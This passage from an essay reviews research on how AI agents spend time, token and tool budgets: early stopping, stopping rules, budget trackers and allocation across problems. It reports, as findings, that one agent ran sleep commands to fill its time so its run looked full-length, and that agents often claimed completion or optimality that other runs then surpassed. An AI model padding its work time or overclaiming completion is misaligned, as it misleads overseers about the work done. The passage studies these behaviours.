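Models searching unaided also waste much of their effort. Astorga and colleagues let another three-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2, explore many partial solutions to four types of problem. When software discarded illegal steps and merged repeated ones, the share of valid final answers rose from 19.8% to 72.8%, and the share of optimal ones from 4.8% to 10.9%. DeepSeek-R1 similarly wasted effort on the knapsack and other problems by repeatedly checking the same intermediate conclusions.

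The paper also proves a limit on what any search can achieve. Suppose the optimum is equally likely to be any of N candidates, so that identifying it takes log₂ N bits of information. If the search has gathered I bits about which candidate it is, the chance of answering correctly is at most (I + 1)/log₂ N. With a million candidates, or about 20 bits, a search that has gathered 9 bits succeeds at most half the time. With a trillion candidates, it succeeds at most a quarter of the time. A larger problem therefore requires a longer search or one that gains more information from each step. The theorem applies to both solvers and language models, and the experiments don't measure how close any model comes to the limit.

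### Two arguments from 2025

Duchnowski and colleagues tested whether wording matters by retelling each knapsack problem as a choice among lemonade customers, Paris sights or party decorations. The rewording lowered the scores of GPT-4o and two other models without extended reasoning by less than six points on average when they answered immediately. DeepSeek-R1's results ranged from 52% for lemonade to 80.7% for party decorations, against 62.7% for the textbook wording. The underlying problem was the same each time, so its difficulty can't explain the spread. R1 often ran out of tokens, so the wording may have affected how long it reasoned more than how well.

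The researchers concluded that models depend heavily on problems they saw in training. The 2026 results support a weaker version of this claim. Guo and Bereyhi found that models handled larger problems when the task had a well-known solution, such as water-filling. But one summary of Gemini's reasoning shows it deriving the water-filling rule without naming it, and Gemini also did well on the less familiar closest-point task whenever its answers met the constraints.

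A more prominent debate began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

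Alex Lawsen objected, in a reply written with Anthropic's Claude, that the test required models to list every move. The Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with ten disks and 32,767 with fifteen, so a model might stop before listing them all even if it could work out the method. Some of the test's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models solved very large ones. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which take only 255 moves, so the length of the answer doesn't fully explain the failures.

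The packing and allocation studies don't show the same drop in reasoning. R1 usually failed because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. In the power-allocation tests, total response time stayed roughly level as the number of channels grew, so the time per channel fell.

### What better arithmetic would not fix

A model that can run code does little of the arithmetic itself. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually added long numbers with a short script and made far fewer errors. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

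Some losses have little to do with calculation. On *EcoAgent-Bench*, GPT-5.4 hardly ever used the research tool it needed for the harder questions, although its budget covered the cost. It may have misjudged what those questions required.

Incomplete search is the most likely explanation for Sol's results on *AlgoWorlds*. Sol rarely broke a rule, usually had all the data, and lost the most value where how much one choice was worth depended on others. Its answers can't show whether Sol was unable to find the better option or stopped looking once it had a valid one.

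Guo and Bereyhi come closest to separating the two. When a model gave a valid but suboptimal power allocation, their software reported its score and prompted it to improve, for up to five attempts in total, without revealing the optimum. The share of valid answers that reached the optimum rose, so the models could find some of the value they had missed at first. But the software did the scoring and kept the best attempt, and the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from just asking the model to continue.

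## Why do agents stop with much of their time unused?

Agents on long engineering tasks tend to stop soon after submitting a piece of work, usually with a message that the job is done. They often stop while there is still value to gain. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in two large collections of recorded runs. The records show how each run's score changed over time, so they could compare runs that stopped with similar runs that continued.

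For one collection of runs, researchers tested seven models on the 36 tasks of *AutoLab*, which include speeding up a sorting routine and training a small language model. Each task has a time budget of 2 to 12 hours. The agent starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and it can edit, test and save new versions until the time runs out. The researchers scored nearly every saved version and used the best score so far as the agent's result. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs, and 665 of those had a complete record and no technical interruption.

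*AutoLab* scores its speed tasks on a logarithmic scale, with 0 for the starting program and 50 out of 100 for a human-written solution. In one two-hour task, the starting program takes about 750 milliseconds and the human solution takes 100. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds over 44 rounds of changes and tests, which is worth about 93 points. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and quit early.

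The other collection comes from FrontierSWE, a public benchmark that gives agents up to 20 hours for each of 34 software tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives the example of rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Zheng and colleagues used 1,517 runs by nine models, and 724 of those runs had a complete record of grades.

On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 66% of the runs, half of them before 32% of the time budget had passed. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, with a median of 53% of the time used. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but nearly all of these early endings came shortly after a submission.

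The seven models in the table differ a great deal in their results on *AutoLab*. The last two columns show the points each model gained after the first 5% of the budget, divided in one column by the time it was allowed and in the other by the time it worked.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Points per budget allowed | Points per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
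| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

Newer OpenAI models can use much more of their time. On *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 95%, compared with GPT-5.5's 21%, although the tasks and harness were also different. On some benchmarks, running out of time is a more common problem than stopping early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of the runs that failed to solve their task timed out.

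### What happens just before a stop

To find out what precedes a stop, Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the time budget. Model ability and task difficulty are the same across these runs, so differences between them reflect how each run has gone so far.

Runs that had improved recently were more likely to stop than sibling runs that had gone longer without improving. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of stopping by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. But an improvement only registers when the agent submits something, and this pattern reflected how recently the agent had submitted. With the time since the last submission of any kind held constant, neither recent improvement nor the current score predicted a stop. The final submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab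 and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs.

This doesn't prove that submitting work causes an agent to stop, because an agent that is about to finish will save its work first. Judging by keywords, about a fifth of the saved versions on *AutoLab* were wrap-up versions, and agents stopped almost immediately after 31% of them, compared with 5% of the others. A disappointing result may also contribute to stopping. Agents stopped almost immediately after 6% of the submissions that set a new best and after 14% to 16% of those that did not.

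When agents ended their own runs on *AutoLab*, they claimed completion in their last message in 86.7% of cases and mentioned the time in 3.4%. Agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of all runs. Claiming completion is odd on these tasks, because the program already works at the start and the agent's job is to keep improving it.

In about a quarter of the closing messages, the agent claimed that its run had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or the point of diminishing returns. Sibling runs later overtook 24% of these runs, compared with 46% of the runs with other completion claims. The stronger claim is somewhat informative, but a harness that used it to stop runs would still stop many too soon.

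Around 11% of the stops look like accidents. In these runs, the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text so that nothing ran, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Sibling runs overtook about two thirds of them.

An agent can also stop because it has misjudged how much work there is. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to process, such as pairs of search queries and products to grade for relevance. Each run had a limit of ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and reused input tokens counting a tenth. Sending every item to a large model would have far exceeded the token limit, so the agents had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small trained model or a set of rules.

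In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of 2.6 million query-product pairs. The file-reading tool returned the first 49 lines and a notice that it had cut the output short. The agent concluded that the file held 49 items, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Encouraging the agent to use more tokens would have helped only if it also led the agent to look at the file again.

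Agents chose to end 39 of the 60 runs in that study. The other 21 ran out of tokens, eight of them before delivering the required file, so using too many tokens was also a common failure. (The next section covers how well agents track their budgets.) Unused budget was also not the main problem in every weak run. Claude Sonnet 5 twice handed one of the tasks to a small ready-made model without training it first. One run used 4.68 million tokens and scored 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other used 1.00 million and scored 0.113. Sonnet 5 scored 0.444 when it answered a sample of the items directly.

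### How much was the unused time worth?

For each run that stopped early, Zheng and colleagues looked for sibling runs that were still working and were within five points of it when it stopped. By the deadline, those siblings had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. On the 750-millisecond task, a gain of 4.8 points means cutting the program's running time by about 18%, however fast the program already is.

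The siblings may have kept working because they still had ideas to try, while the stopped runs had none. The researchers partly addressed this possibility on *AutoLab* by also matching runs on how recently they had improved and how much they had gained lately. The siblings still gained between 4.7 and 8.4 points, depending on the matching. However, whether an agent had run out of ideas can't be determined from scores, so the matching doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

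A harness could use the leftover time by restarting the task whenever an agent quits and keeping the best result. To estimate the benefit, the researchers treated other recorded runs of the same task as the fresh attempts. The average score rose by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. GPT-5.5, which left the most time unused, gained 13.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.3. Keeping the best result is essential, because a harness that returned the final state of the last attempt would have scored about eight points less than a single run.

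The restarts added working time equal to 26% of a task's budget on *AutoLab* and 20% on FrontierSWE, and gained roughly 17 points per full budget of extra work. The models' original runs on *AutoLab* gained 60 to 123 points per budget worked. The unused time was therefore worth much less than the time the agents had used, partly because a fresh attempt has to repeat earlier work before it can improve the result.

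Restarting runs that had stopped improving but had not quit lowered scores. The researchers added a rule that restarted any run after 20% of the budget without a new best. The average score fell by 4.6 points on *AutoLab* and 11.5 on FrontierSWE, compared with restarting only after quits. A stuck agent often has partly finished work that will raise its score later, and a restart discards that work.

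### When is it worth carrying on?

Two runs that have gone equally long without improving can differ widely in how much they gain later. Two GLM-5.2 runs on the same task had each used about 10% of the budget without a new best. The run with 65 points went on to gain 22.7 more, while the run with 91 points gained 1.0.

The difference is headroom, which is how far a run is below the level known to be reachable. The run with 65 points had much more of it. Siblings share the same reachable level, so a run 10 points behind its sibling has 10 points more headroom. Such a run's next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. Time without an improvement had no detectable effect on the size of the next one, but each doubling of that time cut the odds of an improvement coming soon by 26% on FrontierSWE and by only about 8% on AutoLab.

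The stopping rule of Zheng and colleagues can be written as a formula. If p is the chance that the next short step of a run brings a new best score, s is the expected size of that improvement and c is the cost of the step in points, another step pays for itself when

p × s > c.

The chance p falls as the run goes on and as the time since the last improvement grows. The size s depends on headroom.

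Suppose a full budget of time is worth 15 points to the user, about the price at which the researchers' own version of the rule used half a budget on average. With 40 steps in a budget, each step costs 0.375 points. Suppose also that 90 points is known to be reachable, that an improvement closes half the remaining distance on average, and that the chance of an improvement in the next step is 12% for a run that has just improved and 4% for one that has been stuck for a long time. (These last figures are invented.)

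| Best score so far | Headroom | Expected size of an improvement | Value of next step if just improved | Value of next step if long stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 78 | 12 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 86 | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

How long the run has been stuck should affect the agent's decision only with 78 points. With 50 points, the agent should continue even if it has been stuck for a long time, because a step is worth at least 0.80, more than the 0.375 deducted for taking it. With 86 points, it should stop even if it has just improved.

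The researchers prove that the first two answers hold whatever happens later, as long as p and s behave as described. Headroom can only shrink, and the chance of an improvement is never higher than it is just after a new best, so a run that is not worth continuing at 86 points will not become so later. The proof does not settle whether to continue the long-stuck run with 78 points. Its next step is not worth taking for the immediate gain alone, but an improvement would also raise the chance of another one soon after.

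In the recorded runs, ignoring the time since the last improvement would have led to the same choice at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

In the replays, a version of the rule that also restarted agents after they quit beat the best of the simpler policies by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE, when every policy was allowed an average of half the task's budget of working time. It helped most with models that worked too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 14.2 points, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gained at most 1.7.

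The rule depends on knowing what score is reachable. For this, the researchers used the score that the top quarter of other models' runs on the same task had reached. When they used the highest possible score instead, the advantage fell to 2.4 points on AutoLab and 0.6 on FrontierSWE, and the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Someone with a new engineering problem has no record of earlier runs, and neither does an agent working alone, so the agent could not have applied the better version of the rule.

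### The case for stopping early

A time budget is usually an upper limit, so an agent that stops early hasn't broken any instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 stopped earliest on *AutoLab* but gained the most per hour of work, and their short runs don't fully explain that lead. When Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over the same part of the budget, from 5% to 20%, Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first and GPT-5.5 came third.

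On many tasks, more time does not improve the score. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects, and asked agents to work on each for three lengths of time. The longest was typically 16 times the shortest. For all three agents tested, the score was the same at the shortest and longest times on nearly two thirds of the tasks. It rose on about a quarter and fell on most of the rest. Each agent tried each length only once, so luck explains some of these rises and falls.

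Extra time can still make a large difference on a particular task. On one computer-use task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when asked for an hour. Agents also keep making progress on open-ended engineering tasks when they work for longer. *EdgeBench* (2026) uses a harness that prevents agents from stopping. Zheng and colleagues calculate that, of the gains models made between hours two and twelve, 31% to 43% came after hour six. Steady progress would have put 60% of the gains there, so the later hours were less productive but still contributed substantially.

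### Would a stopped agent really do better if it continued?

Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded runs and used sibling runs to stand in for what a stopped run might have done, but they never made a stopped agent continue. Their estimates for restarts also assume that an agent with only part of the budget left would work the same way as one with all of it. They note that agents rarely check the clock, which makes this assumption plausible for the models they studied.

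Newer Claude models seem to take their time limit into account when deciding when to stop. *OWE-Bench* ran live tests with time limits from 1/128 of the normal limit to the full limit. Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75% of whatever limit it had, and Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88%. Opus typically reads its deadline in the first or second step and plans around it. On four of the five tasks that the paper examined closely, Opus stopped when it judged that too little time remained to make another change and check it properly.

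The fifth task was to design an electric aircraft, and Opus could run up to twelve test flights. It always used all twelve and usually stopped within about 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours to spare. In one run it wrote that with no flights left, further changes would be hard to validate. That is a sensible reason to stop, but Opus could have spread the flights out and done more work between them. It did this when the instructions raised the time limit from eight hours to sixteen. Its average working time rose from 2.5 hours to 8.9, and its score rose by 10.8 points out of 100, although no run reached either limit.

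Some of the value an agent leaves unclaimed may therefore depend on a plan it made at the start, and extra time at the end may not recover it. *OWE-Bench* tested extra time directly on two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program in memory. New runs of the same model started from 192 finished solutions and had one more hour to improve them. The average gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

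That result is less discouraging for agents that quit very early, because the original runs had already used most or all of their four hours, when progress had slowed. The new runs also received only the finished solution, without the earlier agent's notes or reasoning. An agent that stops after a fifth of its time, as GPT-5.5 often did, misses the period when gains come faster. A live test on such an agent would be better evidence than either study.

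The replays may also be more accurate about scores than about behavior. On the building and memory tasks, runs with half the time limit ended with about the same score that full-length runs had reached by the halfway point. Cutting a recorded run short therefore gave a fair estimate of a shorter run's score on those tasks, even though Opus plans its work around the limit.

### Do agents know how long their work takes?

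An agent that overestimates how long the next improvement will take may stop while it still has time to make it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to predict how long each of the 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents in separate runs without a time limit.

| Agent | Predictions that were too high | Typical error | Median prediction | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
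| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

The typical error is the factor by which a prediction was too high or too low. People tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

In one run on *OWE-Bench*, Opus 5.5 stopped because it judged 23 minutes too short for another change and a full check. If it overestimated the time needed by a factor of two or three, it had time for both. But the predictions in the table are for whole tasks and come from other models, so they can't show that Opus was wrong. Misjudged time also probably doesn't explain most of the stops on *AutoLab*, where the agents hardly ever mentioned time.

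Agents are much better at estimating how long they have already worked, as long as they can see timestamps. On a sample of 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues from the record, its estimates were off by a factor of more than five, with most of that error coming from short exam questions. Agents that can run commands can usually check the clock as they work.

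Agents don't always use all their time even when directly asked to. When told to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. On each task's longest request, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time. When the requested time increased 16-fold, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer. Fable increased its working time much more on open-ended tasks, where there was more left to improve. Swapping the harnesses on a smaller set of tasks left most of the gap between the models, so the gap comes mainly from the models themselves.

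Astra's better timekeeping partly reflects waiting. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify from timestamped transcripts, it appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command to fill the remaining time. In another 74, it spent the last part of the run rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. If only hours were counted, all of these runs would appear to have used the full budget.

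## Can agents keep track of a budget and spread it well?

Raising an agent's budget sometimes changes nothing, because the agent never comes near the old limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a standard search agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two tools, each with its own limit on calls. One searched the web and returned titles and snippets, and the other opened a page and returned its text. On 289 Chinese questions that require web research, the agent opened fewer than 0.1 pages per question on average. Its accuracy was 30.7% at every limit of 30 calls or more.

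On BrowseComp, a larger set of 1,266 questions, the agent opened a few more pages, but it made almost the same number of calls with a limit of 100 as with a limit of 30.

| Calls allowed per tool | Searches made | Pages opened | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% |

With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page views, the agent used about 14% of its searches and 1.4% of its page views. Liu and colleagues report that it stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, and that it had no count of its remaining calls.

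### Showing the agent what is left

The researchers then added Budget Tracker, which inserts a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. It also starts the run with advice on how to search at different budget levels. With at least 70% of the budget left, for example, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to three pages. With less than 30% left, it should send one narrow query and open at most one page.

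Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but all nine would rarely rise by chance. With a limit of ten calls per tool on BrowseComp, the agent opened 1.09 pages per question, compared with 0.60 for the standard agent, and got 12.8% right, compared with 10.3%. The standard agent needed a limit of 100 to do as well. The agent always received the budget count and the search tips together, so the study can't separate their effects.

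Budget Tracker helped much more on a coding test where agents were running out of budget. With a limit of 50 commands per task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 36.8% of 500 software problems without the note and 55.4% with it. It used about 46 commands per task either way. An average that close to the limit suggests that many runs without the note ran out of commands before finishing, so the note probably helped the agent finish in time. An agent that can't see its budget can lose value by running out as well as by stopping early.

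The full system, BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), also makes the agent plan around its remaining budget. The agent keeps a checklist of steps and the calls each one used. It uses the broad clues in the question first, to find candidate answers, and saves the narrow ones for checking those candidates. Starting with a narrow clue sometimes leads straight to the answer, but it can also use up calls without any progress. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with every clue. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the system accepts the answer, continues the same line of search or switches to a new one. If any budget remains after it accepts an answer, it starts a fresh attempt. At the end, a model picks the best of the accepted answers.

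| Setup on BrowseComp, 100 calls per tool | Correct |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 12.6% |
| Remaining budget shown | 14.6% |
| Planning and checking added | 18.7% |
| Fresh attempts until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

The largest gain comes from the fresh attempts, which the software starts whether or not the agent would have continued. They are also expensive. BATS averaged 87 searches, 14 page views and about $1.10 per question, compared with 14 searches, 1.4 page views and 10 cents for the standard agent. BATS also beat a method that made as many calls across separate runs and took the most common answer, so the extra calls don't explain the whole gain. On the Chinese questions, the accuracy of BATS's first accepted answer rose from 29.8% with three calls per tool to 37.4% with 200, so a larger budget now made a difference.

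### Predicting what is still needed

Knowing how much of a budget is left helps an agent only if it can also judge how much it still needs. Lin and colleagues, who built the warehouse simulation described earlier, tested this in five models using the warehouse, box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, and software repairs.

They first recorded complete runs without enforcing a budget. They then showed each model its own run up to a given step, along with the amount spent so far. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound on what it still needed, or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. They repeated this at every step but the last and compared the predictions with what the rest of the run used.

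For runs that succeeded, a predicted range earned points only if it contained the true figure, and a narrower range earned more. If a run needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scored 0.8, because its width was a fifth of the true figure. A range of 600 to 900 scored zero.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. This optimism leads to overspending, because an agent that thinks it has nearly finished has a reason to continue.

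By contrast, agents usually guessed too high when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how many minutes a task would take. The two studies used different models, tasks and units, so agents may not have the same bias for every kind of budget.

Even these poor predictions had some practical value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model declared the task impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also wrongly gave up most often, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.7, which did so least often.

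The value of a success determines whether that trade is worthwhile. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them fail. Halving the cost of the failed runs saves $25. If the rule also loses three successes, it comes out ahead only if each success is worth less than about $8.30. Asking the agent for a prediction at every step would also use tokens, which would reduce the saving.

Some of this ability is easy to train. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly judged whether it could finish a box-pushing puzzle only 25.5% of the time at first, but about 90% of the time after training on examples. Predicting the amount was harder, and even after further training, the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

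### Ten actions, six problems and no points

Agents often have to split one budget across several tasks. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for each set. In one version, the model wrote its answers under a token limit. In the other, an agent could run code under a limit on its actions, and the harness showed it how many it had left. The limit was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used on average without a limit.

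To find out how well each model could have done, the researchers ran it on every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels. They then assigned each problem one of these budgets, or none, to maximize the expected number of correct answers within the shared limit. This reference allocation solves a knapsack problem in which each item comes in several sizes and at most one size of each item can be packed. It relies only on the same model's successes in the separate runs, so a problem the model never solved can't add to the gap.

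In one run, the agent DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems. It noted the limit, started with problem C and never moved on to another problem.

| Problem | Difficulty | Fewest actions in a successful separate run | Actions spent in the shared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medium | 2 | 0 |
| B | Easy | 2 | 0 |
| C | Easy | 3 | 10 |
| D | Easy | 2 | 0 |
| E | Medium | 2 | 0 |
| F | Hard | Never solved | 0 |

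The agent used five actions to write and rewrite a program and three to fix its file and compilation errors. The ninth action produced a program that compiled, and the tenth tested it on a sample. The program was wrong, and the agent scored zero.

The run that used the whole budget earned no points, but the model could have earned four by solving problems A, B, D and E in eight actions. The remaining two actions, 20% of the budget, would have had no obvious use even under this plan, the best on record, since C needed at least three and the model had never solved F.

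The agent could still have recovered quite late. After five actions it had enough budget left for two of the other problems, and after eight it had enough for one. Each repair was a sensible response to the latest error, but the agent never checked whether its next two actions would be worth more on another problem. It had stated its limit correctly at the start, so better counting would not have helped.

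The separate runs may make the four points look easier to get than they were. The table gives the lowest cost at which at least one attempt succeeded, and a repeat might have failed. The whole benchmark has this problem, because picking the best allocation from only five attempts per level favors lucky results. The reference beat the model's actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other, but some of its advantage is probably luck.

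The gaps also differ too much between models to support a general conclusion. With the looser limit on actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.12 correct answers per set in abstract reasoning, against 5.34 for the reference, while Tencent's Hy-3 averaged 0.80 against 4.32.

Models that wrote out their answers tended to favor whichever problem came first. With the tighter limit, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the text that the researchers could assign to a problem, depending on the model. An equal share would have been 16.7%, and the problems were in random order, so position was unrelated to difficulty. With the looser limit, at least three of the six models would have done better by dividing their tokens equally.

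### Plans that the model cannot keep

A model might divide a budget better if it had to plan before starting. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested this by giving models pools of 30 problems and, in the main test, half the tokens they had needed to attempt them all. Each model chose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each one. The researchers scored a plan as

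(problems solved − average for random plans) ÷ (best possible − average for random plans).

A plan that solves nine problems scores 0.5 if random plans solve six on average and the best possible plan solves twelve.

The researchers scored every plan in two ways. For the first score, they let each attempt run to its natural length, so only the choice and order of problems mattered. These scores varied widely, and no model did best in all four subjects. For the second, they cut off each attempt at the number of tokens the model had assigned to it. Most of the 30 model configurations then scored below zero, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning scored above zero in every subject.

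The models often gave problems too few tokens to finish, and an unfinished attempt earns nothing. Suppose a model has 3,000 tokens and faces three problems that each need 1,100. Giving each problem 1,000 tokens uses the whole budget and solves none, while giving 1,500 to each of two problems solves both. Spreading a budget evenly can therefore lose as much value as concentrating it on one problem, as DeepSeek-Chat did.

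The random plans ran without cutoffs, which makes the comparison harsher on the models than it looks. The negative scores therefore don't show that the models chose their token limits worse than chance.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also replaced solvable problems with unsolvable ones. When every problem was unsolvable, the best plan was to attempt none. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three quarters of them. Two reasoning models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, left out fewer than 8% and planned to spend tokens on the rest.

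### When a larger budget makes a better tool affordable

An agent that takes its budget into account should change its behavior once it can afford a tool it needs. *EcoAgent-Bench* sets budgets both below and above the cost of answering its harder questions, which need the expensive research tool. CostBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, tested whether agents could find the lowest-cost sequence of priced tools, with prices that could change along the way.

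That tool cost 260 units, compared with 18 for a local document search and 70 for a web search. GPT-5.4 could not afford the tool with a budget of 202. It hardly ever bought the tool at the two larger budgets either, so being able to afford it made almost no difference.

Small tool calls can also use up the budget needed for a large one. In one task, GPT-5.4 had 480 units to find out which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. It spent 228 units on local and web searches, then gave up with 252 left, eight too few for the research tool. Stopping was reasonable by then, and the mistake was the earlier spending.

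With larger budgets, Gemini 2.5 Pro bought the research tool more often on easy questions that didn't need it. The prices are in invented units and each agent tried each question only once per budget, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5.4 failed to buy the tool in 226 of the 230 runs where it could afford it, which is too consistent to be chance.

### Useless results and one more search

Some agents keep using a tool after they have recognized that it isn't helping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions, a search tool and eight actions, then made the tool return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that the question wouldn't influence the original run. In every model with recorded judgments, the copies called the failing tool's results useless 97%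 to 100% of the time.

The agents rarely acted on this. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and otherwise mostly kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right from what it already knew or had worked out.

Continuing can be reasonable, since a tool may recover or a better query may work. The original instructions also didn't mention the action limit or say that a missing answer counted as wrong, so Zhang and colleagues added this information and a counter. The three smallest models then answered more often, but mainly on their last allowed action. When the limit rose from eight actions to sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth instead and made about twice as many calls to the broken tool, with no gain in accuracy.

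To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of time, the researchers compared runs at the same step. In some runs, every result so far had been useless. In others, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that responds to evidence that a tool is failing should stop more often in the first group. The four open models stopped less often in that group, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Some of this difference may be sensible, because an agent with one useful result has more to base an answer on.

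The three smallest models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop when the researchers showed them a running total of the results they had judged useless, so miscounting doesn't explain the failure to stop either. Agents reliably stopped in response to the evidence only when the harness forced them to answer after five useless results in a row. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Haiku, across tests that included tools that worked and tools that recovered after failing. The tools that recovered did so after at most three failures, so five may not be the right threshold elsewhere.

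Extended reasoning replaced overspending with quitting too soon. On questions with a failing tool, Qwen3-32B answered from memory 97% of the time with extended reasoning, up from 11% without it. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the reasoning version had already answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly based its decision to stop on the evidence without help, and it still often searched until it ran out of actions.

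### Thrift, waste or insensitivity?

A thrifty agent bases its spending on how much another call would gain. GPT-5.4 looked thrifty on the easy questions in *EcoAgent-Bench*, but it held back just as much when the answer required the expensive tool. General wastefulness doesn't explain the failures either, because the same model can overspend on one task and give up on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro went over budget on 99% of the easy questions in the benchmark's main test, yet it gave up for lack of evidence on 59% of all the answerable questions.

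Insensitivity to the limit explains both failures more simply. An agent that makes about 14 searches whatever its limit will run out when the limit is 10 and leave most of its searches unused when the limit is 100. The R³-Bench runs show a similar shift. Annotators assigned a main cause to each miss on a problem that the reference allocation would have solved. The table gives the most common cause for three models at each limit.

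| Agent | Tighter limit: spent the budget on other problems | Looser limit: stopped after partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 38% |
| Hy-3 | 95% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 55% |

These agents could see how many actions they had left throughout, so showing the budget is not always enough. Some agents seem to ignore the number, and others, like the small models with the broken search tool, treat it as a deadline. Neither group compares the next action with other uses of the same budget.

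Some stronger agents don't have this weakness. With the looser limit on actions, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 3% to 11% of the reference allocation in all three subjects. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 planned its engineering work around its deadline.

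## Are models too cautious with money and stock?

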